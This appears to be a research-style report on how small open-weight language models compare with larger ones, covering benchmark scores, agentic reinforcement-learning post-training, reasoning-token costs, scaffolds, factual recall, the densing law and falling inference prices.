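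Qwen3.8-27B no longer ties with Luna in version 4.3.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* lists scores of 37 for Luna and 34 for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither model had changed, but the new version of the index dropped GPQA Diamond and added more office work and harder command-line tasks.

On those command-line tasks, Qwen3.8-27B completes 79.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 5.6% of Terminal-Bench 4.0. It completes 0.5% of a related set of scientific tasks. A small model can score about as well as larger ones on a benchmark they have all nearly mastered, then fall behind on the next one. The 3-point gap is only a hint of this, because it comes from a single pair of models. But a claim that a small model has caught up should include the test's name and version.

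On the newer version of its index (5.0.2), Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8-27B a score of 20, compared with a median of 11 for open-weight models of similar size (4 to 40 billion parameters).

### Other models of similar size

Qwen's mixture-of-experts model also improved. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its April successor have the same total and active parameter counts, but Alibaba Cloud reports that the successor scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (73.4, up from 70.0), SWE-bench Pro (49.5, up from 44.6) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (51.5, up from 40.5). MMLU-Pro barely changed (85.3 to 85.2). The 27B models followed the same pattern over the same two months, but the two results aren't independent because the models share a developer and presumably much of their training.

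Models of similar size and age can score far apart. Qwen reports a score of 52.0 on SWE-bench Verified for Google's Gemma 4 31B, another dense open-weight model from the spring of 2026. That is 23 points below Qwen3.5-27B. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen reports 42.9 for Gemma, slightly more than Qwen3.5-27B's 41.6. The first test ran in Qwen's internal scaffold and the second in a public one, Terminus-2, so Gemma's SWE-bench score may be lower because Qwen built its scaffold around its own models. Gemma may also just be weaker at repairing code. In the April comparison relayed by HyperAI Super Neural, Artificial Analysis put the two models only 3 points apart overall, at 42 and 39.

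#### Meta after Llama

Meta has also returned to this size. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced Muse Glimmer-30B on 10 August, four days before Qwen3.8-27B. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* describes it as Meta's first open-weight language model since the Llama series. It is dense, like the Llamas, but it has a new design and reasons before it answers. Meta trained it partly to imitate Muse Spark, a more capable model available only through Meta's own service.

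GPQA Diamond is the only test that connects Muse Glimmer to the Llama models in the earlier comparison. Meta reported 50.5 for Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and Qwen lists 83.5 for Muse Glimmer, which has less than half as many parameters. The test setups differ, but not enough to explain a 33-point gap. These scores don't show how the two models would compare at office work. Testing that would require running Muse Glimmer in the old simulated company.

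Muse Glimmer also came out almost four months after Qwen3.6-27B and is slightly larger, yet it is mostly behind in Qwen's tests. It scores 51.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 63.4 for Qwen3.6-27B, and 51.2 on SWE-bench Pro, against 53.5. It leads by 2 points at operating a desktop computer and by 8 at following instructions. Qwen is a competitor, so the exact margins deserve some caution. Still, a later release doesn't reliably mean a better model when the developers are different, and a trend drawn through each month's best small model would track one or two companies rather than small models in general.

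## Training and reasoning that raise scores at a fixed size

Each 27-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly outscored the one before it, although the size and architecture stayed the same. Qwen doesn't publish enough about its training to show why. Some research teams do publish their methods, and a few have measured the effect of changing only a small model's training. A model of the same size can also score higher if it writes more reasoning for each task or runs in a better scaffold.

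### How agentic post-training works

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAgent, a method for teaching small models to use tools. First, a larger model, Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters, 22 billion active), takes a short description of an imaginary person and generates a job for an agent, a workflow for the job and the tools it requires. In one example, the job is a weekly family newsletter for an elderly person, and the tools transcribe voice messages, find quotations, describe photos and lay out an email. The larger model also adds a prohibition, which in this example is that the agent must not transcribe a recording without confirming that it lasts 90 seconds or less.

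Next, the larger model moves most of the detail in the instruction into private notes for a simulated user. The agent sees little more than a request for a newsletter, so it has to ask the user about the recording and the photo.

A smaller language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, simulates the user and all the tools. When the agent calls the quotation finder, for example, this model writes a plausible result. It also keeps a list of earlier calls and their results, so that the same call returns the same result in every attempt. Otherwise, an action could look good in one attempt and bad in another only because the simulated results differed.

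The small model then attempts each task 16 times. The attempts differ because its choice of tokens is partly random. A language model grades each attempt against a rubric for that task. The reward is 0 if the small model did something forbidden. Otherwise, it is the average of the share of subgoals completed and the share of required questions asked. The newsletter task has seven subgoals and five required questions, so an attempt that completes five subgoals and asks four of the questions gets (5/7 + 4/5) / 2, or about 0.76.

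The last step reinforces whatever worked. SynthAgent uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Hiding details from the agent is meant to prevent this, because an instruction that spelled out the whole workflow would lead to 16 nearly identical attempts. On a set of retail tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.5 before training, 35.3 after Lyu and colleagues trained it with no details hidden, and 57.2 after they trained it with details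 hidden.

A model also needs harder tasks as it improves. *Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, repeated the cycle for several rounds and added complications after each one. If the agent has learned to book a flight, Qwen3-235B might write a new task in which the flight has sold out and the traveller must still arrive that night. The simulated user may also try to mislead the agent. In one task, a coach asks the agent to nominate a player for an award and update the player's profile, and says the academic office has confirmed the player is eligible. But the player's records show grades below the minimum and a disciplinary hold. The agent passes only if it refuses the nomination and still updates the profile.

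### Four comparisons at a fixed size

The table compares models before and after this kind of training, with larger models for reference. One of these larger models, Devstral-2, also had special training for agentic coding.

| Trained model | Test | Before | After | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticQwen-8B | τ²-bench and BFCL | 23.8 | 47.4 | 52.0 (Qwen3-235B) |
| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | τ²-bench and BFCL | 36.2 | 50.2 | 52.0 (Qwen3-235B) |
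| SynthAgent-14B | τ²-bench and BFCL | 30.6 | 46.3 | 49.7 (Qwen3-235B) |
| DeepSWE-preview, 32B | SWE-bench Verified, in R2E-Gym | 23.9 | 34.4 | 34.9 (Devstral-2, 123B) |

τ²-bench has 278 customer-service tasks for an airline, a phone company and a retailer. The agent succeeds only if the company's records end up exactly right. The BFCL tasks here are 800 multi-step jobs, some of which lack a tool or a piece of information that the agent needs. The scores are averages over seven parts of the two benchmarks.

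AgenticQwen-8B's 24-point gain closed 84% of the gap to Qwen3-235B, which has 29 times as many total parameters and almost three times as many active ones. That gain is far too large to be luck. The remaining 4.6-point gap is less certain, because the difference between the two models' average scores has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points.

The kind of training task matters a lot. ToolStar, another group's method, used reinforcement learning on 30,000 mathematics and search problems and raised the same 14-billion-parameter model's average only from 30.6 to 35.7. SynthAgent raised it to 46.3 with about 15,000 tool-use tasks and 4,000 of the ToolStar problems.

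AgenticQwen-8B's gains were uneven. Its score on the phone company's tasks rose from 7.9 to 53.5, level with Qwen3-235B. On BFCL's long conversations, it scored 40.5, while the larger model scored 54.0. It also trailed the larger model by 2 to 10 points on three web-search benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues suggest that its limit of about 40,000 tokens of text may be part of the reason.

The two papers report different averages for Qwen3-235B, 49.7 and 52.0. Their results for it are identical on six of the seven parts, and the whole difference comes from the phone company's tasks, where it scores 37.7 in one paper and 53.2 in the other. The exact gap between the small models and the large one therefore isn't well established.

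Neither team gave Qwen3-235B the same training, so, as with Llama 3.3, we don't know whether the larger model would have gained just as much. Both teams also ran the untrained models with reasoning switched off, and a Qwen3-8B that reasoned before acting might have started well above 23.8. The tests consist mainly of calls to well-described functions, which is very different from working with the browsers, chat messages and cluttered files of the simulated company.

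#### The same training in another scaffold

DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B after reinforcement learning on coding problems, and is unrelated to the DeepSWE 1.1 benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran both models ten times, and DeepSWE-preview scored 10.5 points higher. The 95% interval for that gain on these 500 problems is about 1.3 points either way, so luck between runs can't explain it.

However, the gain from training depends on the settings. At a temperature of 0 in the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 19.2% of the problems, while the base model it was trained from solved 22.3%. At the same temperature in a simpler scaffold written by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% and the base model 16.4%.

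Their results also include a small model that only seems to catch up. DeepSWE-preview, with 32 billion parameters, was level with Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion, in R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it. In the simpler scaffold, which was not used to train either model, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%.

#### Commercial releases

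Commercial updates can also show gains at a fixed size, though with less detail about the cause. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a 10-point rise on its index between the April and July versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which share one architecture. The July version also scored 6 points above the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro from the spring. The effect of training will be harder to isolate for Alibaba's newest small model, which uses the company's latest architecture, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Comparing it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would mix changes in architecture and training.

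### Distillation needs a larger model first

In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. To distil an agent, developers record everything the large model writes and does while completing many tasks, then train the small model to assign a high probability to the same tokens. Reinforcement learning instead trains the small model on its own attempts, including bad ones, and makes the higher-reward attempts more likely.

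Lyu and colleagues found that, with equal amounts of data, training the small model to copy Qwen3-235B's attempts improved it much less than reinforcement learning did. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of attempts a model produces when it explores on its own.

Distillation requires a larger model that someone has already paid to train, and a student that only copies its teacher has no obvious way to surpass it. Meta used distillation for Muse Glimmer and may have used it for Llama 3.3.

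Reinforcement learning reduces small models' dependence on a larger teacher but doesn't eliminate it. In both of these projects, Qwen3-235B generated the tasks. For AgenticQwen, it also simulated the user and the tools, graded the attempts and screened out new tasks that a strong model couldn't solve. After three rounds, the small models scored close to Qwen3-235B, and Lyu and colleagues stopped because they expected little from further rounds. The limit may have come from the teacher or from the small models' own capacity, but nobody has tested which.

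Some of the supporting roles in training don't need a large model. SynthAgent's simulated tools worked as well when a 30-billion-parameter model simulated them as when Qwen3-235B did. In programming, a project's own tests can supply the reward, so no model has to grade the work.

Still, if much of the improvement in small models comes from larger ones, we should expect small models to remain behind large ones, and to improve more slowly if progress in large ones slows.

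### Reasoning tokens in place of parameters

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so a rough estimate for a whole task is

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

measured in arithmetic operations. By this estimate, a dense model with 27 billion parameters can write 15 tokens for the computation that Llama 3.1 405B spends on one. If it uses the extra tokens to plan, check its work and try another approach, it may solve problems that it would otherwise fail. *Exstill* (2026) cites a finding by Snell and colleagues that a small model can use extra computation to beat one 14 times its size, provided it can already solve the problems some of the time. Extra reasoning helps a model find an answer that is within its reach. It does much less when the small model has almost no chance of success.

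Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8-27B at four settings on version 5.0.2 of its index. The token counts cover the whole set of tests.

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 37.5 million | 15.0 |
| Low | 16 | 77.3 million | 19.3 |
| Medium | 18 | 89.3 million | 23.1 |
| Extra high | 20 | 128 million | 27.9 |

The score doubles without any change to the parameters. The model scores slightly below the median of 11 for open-weight models in its size class at the lowest setting, and far above it at the highest. Much of the apparent improvement in small models can therefore come from the same model doing more work per task.

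The first extra tokens raise the score the most. Low effort adds 6 points and uses about 40 million extra tokens, while going from low to extra high adds 4 points and uses another 51 million. GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model, has a similar pattern on its developer's coding benchmark, where *Exstill* reports 31.4% with about 50,000 output tokens per task and 34.5% with about 75,000.

A small model can generate more tokens than a larger one and still score lower. On *OckBench* (2025), a test of reasoning efficiency whose current version includes models from 2026, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and answered 21.5% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and answered 67.5% correctly. The larger model has 17 billion active parameters, so by the estimate above, the 9-billion-parameter model used more than twice as much computation and achieved less than a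 third of the accuracy.

### When a small model stops being cheaper

If we count only the tokens a model writes, a small model costs less per attempt as long as

(tokens the small model writes / tokens the large model writes) < (large model's price per token / small model's price per token)

As with the Llama models, the cost of finished work also depends on how often each model succeeds.

This leaves plenty of room for extra reasoning when the larger model is dense, but may leave none when it is a mixture-of-experts model. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists nearly equal scores, 34 for Qwen and 35 for DeepSeek, but a cost per task of $0.82 for Qwen and $0.22 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, over ten times as many as Qwen, but only 13 billion are active, so Qwen would have to write less than half as many tokens to use less computation.

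A model with well over a trillion parameters can cost less per task than one with 27 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* lists a cost of $0.04 per task for the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort and $0.26 for Qwen3.8-27B at low effort.

Discounts explain some of this. A hosting company can store its work on a piece of text and charge less when that text is sent again, as an agent's history is at every step. DeepSeek discounts repeated text by about 98% and Alibaba by 80%. So these figures are better evidence of what users pay than of how much computation each model needs.

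The discount matters for agents because most of their bill is for input. On version 5.0.2 of the index, Artificial Analysis recorded 9.87 billion input tokens and 128 million output tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, or 77 input tokens for each output token. At Alibaba's prices, the output would cost $384. The input would cost $987 if every token got the discount and $4,935 if none did, so input makes up at least 72% of the total. The average task cost $3.53.

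When a model answers single questions, reasoning can account for most of the cost of the text it generates. The median share was 94.7% in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study that includes tests such as GPQA Diamond. An agent's costs depend more on how many steps it takes and how much history it carries, and reasoning can increase or reduce both. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort made agents more expensive even on tasks they could solve at low effort. But switching reasoning off could cost more than any other setting, because the agent then processed more input.

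Speed doesn't follow size closely. AgenticQwen-30B-A3B has about a seventh as many active parameters as Qwen3-235B, but in Alibaba's agent system it took only about a quarter less time per task (344 seconds versus 450) on GAIA, a test that combines search with other tools.

People who run models on their own hardware have a different reason to prefer a small one. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Flash needs eight H100 chips to hold its parameters and Qwen3.8-27B needs one, so a user with a single chip may be happy to wait for the smaller model's longer answer.

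### Scaffolds built for small models

In *EFFGEN*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold designed for small models. It shortens and simplifies instructions, splits up complicated tasks and manages the model's memory. Across 13 benchmarks, the scaffold beat the best alternative by 13.2 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 6.0 points with a 32-billion-parameter model, which suggests that small models gain more from a good scaffold.

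However, the best alternative was no scaffold at all for the smallest model and AutoGen, another scaffold, for the largest. Compared with no scaffold, EffGen added almost the same amount at both sizes, 13.2 points for the small model and 12.7 for the large one. The part of EffGen that helps does change with size. Removing the simplified instructions lowered the small model's score by 11.2 points and the large one's by 2.4. Several of the benchmarks are ordinary school mathematics or multiple-choice questions, so the averages are weak evidence about performance on long office tasks.

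More elaborate scaffolds can waste computation. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries with teams of agents on five programming tasks. The teams used 6.36 times as much energy on average but were less accurate on four of the five tasks.

### Facts take up parameters

Training can teach an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools almost as well as a much larger one, but the smaller model can store fewer facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model can store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 8 billion parameters could hold 2 gigabytes of facts, 27 billion about 7 gigabytes, and 405 billion about 101 gigabytes. Other estimates go as high as 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise all three figures proportionally.

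Skills take fewer parameters to store than facts because one procedure serves many tasks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, and argues that better training can shrink all but the share for facts. The division is a useful simplification, since nobody can identify which parameters belong to each share.

Measurements of factual recall are fairly consistent with this. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, including several generations of Llama, and found that each doubling in size improves factual recall by about the same amount. Size alone accounts for 79% of the variation. Llama models did better than their size predicts and Qwen and Gemma models did worse, so training and data matter too. But these differences raised or lowered a family's results without changing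 how much it gained from size.

The same trend held for mixture-of-experts models when the researchers plotted them by total parameters. This may be why Qwen3.5-397B-A17B kept its 11-point lead over the 27B models on factual questions about images, even though it has fewer active parameters.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to recall. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts never stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. With reasoning, that share fell to 11 or 12%. Reasoning can therefore help a model recall facts it has stored, but it helps least with facts the model never stored, which is where small models are weakest.

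Tool use also improves with size. Before any extra training, the Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters averaged 23.8, 36.0 and 52.0 on τ²-bench and BFCL. But a modest amount of training then raised the smallest model above the 32-billion-parameter one, and there is no comparable result for stored facts. None of these studies measured both tool use and stored facts in the same models, so this comparison relies on separate experiments.

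### Looking facts up at work

Xu and colleagues invented most of the facts in the simulated software company, so no model could have memorized them. A large model has to ask when a simulated coworker is free, just as a small one does. Benchmarks like this mostly test skills that training can improve at a fixed size, so they may show small models closer to large ones than a test of professional knowledge would. Qwen3.8-27B completes 79.8% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, but its accuracy is 17.3% on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall.

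Web search can make up for a lot of missing knowledge. Srivastava and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model with web search in EffGen correctly answered 76% of questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while a 32-billion-parameter model working from memory answered 14%. The sample was apparently only about 50 questions, but a gap this large would still appear in a larger sample.

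A search tool alone isn't enough, though, because the model has to write a sensible query, find the answer in the results and try again if it isn't there. With the same search engine and no scaffold, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 14% of the questions and the 32-billion-parameter model 38%. Size still matters for this, as a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 40% with EffGen's help and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 84%.

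Irrelevant material also misleads small models more easily than large ones. On a set of school science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67% from memory, but 59% and 54% when two common scaffolds let it look up related material. It often abandoned a correct answer after reading something irrelevant. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 93% from memory, and 93% and 89% with the same scaffolds.

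An agent must also realise that it needs to look something up. In the tax-form task, the instruction names the official guidance, so even a model that knows nothing about research credits can open the right document. An agent that receives a contract with an unusual clause gets no such hint, and it may never think to check the clause unless it knows what contracts normally contain.

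## Converting a score into an equivalent parameter count

When training lets a small model perform like a larger one, we can measure the gain by the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Xiao and colleagues call this number the effective parameter size. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its effective size is 12 billion and its capability density, the ratio of effective to actual size, is 12/4 = 3.

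There is rarely a reference model of exactly the right size, so the conversion uses an estimated curve that relates parameter count to score, applied in reverse to find the parameter count that corresponds to a given score.

### From size to loss to score

Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens of text per parameter. They then fitted the usual scaling formula, which relates loss (L) to parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

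L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

Here, the loss L measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer to a test question, rather than ordinary text. The answer includes a chain of reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote.

Models this small mostly do no better than guessing on the tests, so their scores reveal little about how score depends on loss. For that, the researchers used better-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 family and fitted an S-shaped curve:

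S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

S is the score, d is the floor (roughly the score from guessing), and c is the distance from the floor to the ceiling. The score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling when the loss equals l. The constant γ sets the steepness of the curve and is negative because scores rise as loss falls. A curve fitted only to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

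To get the effective size of a new model, one solves both equations backwards from its score:

L̂ = l − (1/γ)·ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − b·D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

ρ = N̂ / N

L̂ is the loss that corresponds to the score, N̂ is the effective size, N is now the new model's actual size, and ρ is its density. D₀ is 1 trillion tokens, so N̂ is the size a reference model trained on that many tokens would need to get the same score.

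The exponent −1/α turns small errors in the loss into large errors in N̂. With an illustrative α of 0.3, underestimating the term in the outer brackets by 10% overstates the effective size by 42%. As L̂ approaches b·D₀^(−β), the effective size goes to infinity, because a reference model trained on only 1 trillion tokens of text could not reach that loss at any size.

### The densing law

In December 2024, Xiao and colleagues applied this method to 29 open base models, which had not been post-trained. They used five tests: MMLU for general knowledge, BBH for reasoning, MATH for competition mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for short Python programs. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3.

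They then fitted a line to the highest density at each date:

ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

Here t is the number of days since the release of the first Llama, and they estimated A at about 0.007. At that rate, the maximum density doubles every 3.3 months, or grows about twelvefold a year. They named this trend the densing law. For example, they say MiniCPM-1-2.4B performed about as well as Mistral-7B, a model four months older, with 35% of its parameters.

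The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covered 51 models released up to April 2025 and put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Neither version includes the 2026 Qwen models.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth largely to more and better pre-training data. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Shrinking an existing large model usually didn't help. Of the pruned or distilled models they checked, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspect developers had not trained the others for long enough after shrinking them.

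### Reference curves for agents

All five tests ask for a single answer, and the model can't look anything up or fix its code after an error message. There is no established equivalent for agents.

The closest available evidence comes from *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), which applied one training recipe for research agents to models with 1, 4 and 30 billion parameters. Their average accuracy was 20.4%, 32.7% and 48.9%, respectively. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, scored 43.0%. On a reference curve drawn from the three trained models, that score gives DeepSeek-V3.1 an effective size of only about 15 billion parameters and a density (effective size divided by actual size) of 0.02. This result mostly reflects the reference models' special training for this kind of task and is not a reasonable measure of DeepSeek-V3.1 as a whole.

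The curve is also flawed because the 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model has.

A proper curve of agentic score against parameter count would require testing many models as agents, which is expensive. *PACE* (2026) explores whether cheaper tests of skills such as planning and code generation can predict agentic scores. If they can, estimating effective sizes for agents would become much more practical. But function-calling scores, the obvious substitute, don't always track agentic performance. Llama 3.3 improved greatly on office tasks while its function-calling score fell slightly.

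### An illustration with the Llama models

The two Llama 3.1 models can serve as a tiny reference family because Meta trained both on about the same amount of data. Suppose that the log-odds of completing an office task rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = u + v·ln(N)

where p is the success rate and N is the size in billions of parameters. The line through Llama 3.1 70B (3 of 175 tasks) and Llama 3.1 405B (13 of 175) has u = −7.74 and v = 0.87. Llama 3.3 completed 12 tasks, which corresponds to about 367 billion parameters. Its density is therefore about 5.2, on a scale where both older models have a density of 1.

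Meta released Llama 3.3 136 days after the other two. The densing law predicts that density grows by a factor of e^(0.007 × 136), or 2.6, over that time. On the same line, a 70-billion-parameter model with a density of 2.6 would complete about 7 tasks, so Llama 3.3 seems to have improved faster than the law predicts.

This is only an illustration, and the numbers can't support a law. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the data can't show whether the line has the right shape. The points are also very uncertain. If Llama 3.3 had completed 10 tasks instead of 12, its effective size would be about 293 billion parameters and its density 4.2. If the 405B model had completed 10 and Llama 3.3 still 12, Llama 3.3's effective size would be 533 billion, which is larger than either reference model. One 136-day interval also can't show whether growth is steady.

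More fundamentally, the comparison with 2.6 is also unfair because the published law excludes post-trained models. Xiao and colleagues left them out partly because post-training data may resemble the tests. Llama 3.3 appears to have the same pre-trained base as Llama 3.1 70B, so their method would probably show no change in density between the two, rather than a gain from 1 to 5.2.

The choice of test matters even more than the parameter counts. The table repeats the calculation with the scores Meta reported for the same three models.

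| Test | Effective size of Llama 3.3 70B | Density |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 70 billion | 1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic and professional knowledge | 129 billion | 1.8 |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | 346 billion | 4.9 |
| Simulated office tasks | 367 billion | 5.2 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 1.2 trillion | 17 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 365 trillion | 5,200 |

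The last result is meaningless. Llama 3.1 405B beat Llama 3.1 70B by only 1.1 points on IFEval, so the line is almost flat, and extending it to Llama 3.3's score, 3.5 points above the 405B model's, gives an implausibly large effective size. An effective size is only informative when size clearly affects the reference models' scores on a test and the new model's score falls between them.

### What the growth rate depends on

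Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate varies with the reference models and the tests. They used the reference models to estimate α, and under the formula for N̂, the doubling time of the effective size is proportional to α for a given set of losses. If the true α were 50% higher than their estimate, the doubling time would be about 5 months instead of 3.3. The reference models had fewer than a billion parameters and at most 50 billion training tokens, but they applied the estimate to Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost 500 times the size of the largest reference model.

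*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a post by two researchers who give their names as Benjamin and Lawrence, calls the densing law "suspicious". They object to the tiny in-house reference models, to confounding factors that Xiao and colleagues didn't control for, and to "statistical tricks" that inflate the significance of the result. They don't explain the statistical objection in the post, so it is hard to assess. A more specific objection is that developers may simply be using more and more computation to train small models. This fits the growth in training data that Xiao and colleagues describe. It also fits an estimate in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that better techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year, which is far slower than a twelvefold rise in density. A small model that took ten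 times the training effort is still useful to the person who runs it, but its density then reflects the extra training as well as the developers' skill.

The law is also based only on the densest model at each date. Releasing more models raises the expected record even if none of them is better, because the record tends to go to a model whose density was overestimated by chance. If each measured density is off by a random factor of about 1.5, the best of 20 equally good models would typically look about a third denser than the best of 5. This effect makes the trend steeper but is much too small to explain it.

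Record densities are a poor guide to large models. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models of its time but not among the densest, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers lack the resources to fully optimise the training of such huge models. If so, Llama 3.1 405B was fairly easy for a smaller model to match.

Developers also know the tests. All five were several years old by the end of 2024, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that contamination (test questions or close relatives of them in the training data) makes some densities inaccurate. Contamination can distort a growth rate without changing the ranking of the models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for AI services from thousands of benchmark scores, then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998, but the estimated yearly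 change in price shifted by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6. A densing law built on leaderboard scores could be wrong by a similar amount even if it ranks every model correctly.

A mixture-of-experts model has two densities, one based on total parameters and one on active parameters. If Qwen3.5-397B-A17B matched a dense reference model with 100 billion parameters, its density would be 0.25 by total parameters and 5.9 by active ones. A developer who switches from dense models to mixtures of experts can therefore raise the active-parameter density while lowering the total-parameter density.

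Reasoning adds a further complication. Qwen3.8-27B doubled its index score between its lowest and highest settings, so it has several effective sizes and one actual size. Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing parameters with computation in future work and defining density as

(computation the reference model would need) / (computation the model actually used)

This would put dense models, mixtures of experts and reasoning models on one scale. It would also suit agents better because it could count every step.

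### Factual recall does not follow the law

If density rose for every kind of ability, a new small model should also recall more facts than an old one of the same size. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this with 1,400 factual questions, from the capital of Portugal to the research field of little-known computer scientists. It compares 100 open-weight models from different dates, controlling for size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. At the published rate of density growth, it would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

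Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis on an earlier version of the data. The trend stayed flat when they allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out reasoning variants, or changed the scoring. They disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues didn't set out to measure recall of obscure facts.

Li also estimated the sizes of closed models by converting their scores on the questions into parameter counts. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't consider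 even the corrected estimate reliable. Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives each estimate as a range that extends about threefold in either direction.

For mixtures of experts, Li found that total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41 (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for). Benjamin and Lawrence think these values overstate the difference. Most of the models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and a range that narrow lowers R² by itself. In the version they checked, the typical error in predicted size was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active parameters.

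### The falling cost of a fixed score

People who pay for a model by the token may not care how many parameters it has, so several researchers have instead measured how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score falls. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* tracks the price per token of models that reach a given score on six benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) look at the price of running the benchmarks. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* covers coding problems in which the model revises its program after feedback, and CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses Artificial Analysis' figures for cost per task.

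| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* | Cost of a fixed score on iterative coding | About 64-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed index level | About 30-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
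| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality, across the market | About 2-fold |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | None recently |

Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In one example, OpenAI's o3 could reach 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. They also found that the cost of reaching a score falls fastest when the score is new, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Estimates based mostly on recently reached scores will therefore be higher, which may explain some of the spread in the table.

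Most of these sources track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu instead estimates how prices changed across all the models on sale, including overpriced ones that a careful buyer would avoid. This probably explains much of the difference between a 13-fold price drop and a twofold one. Zhu's price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

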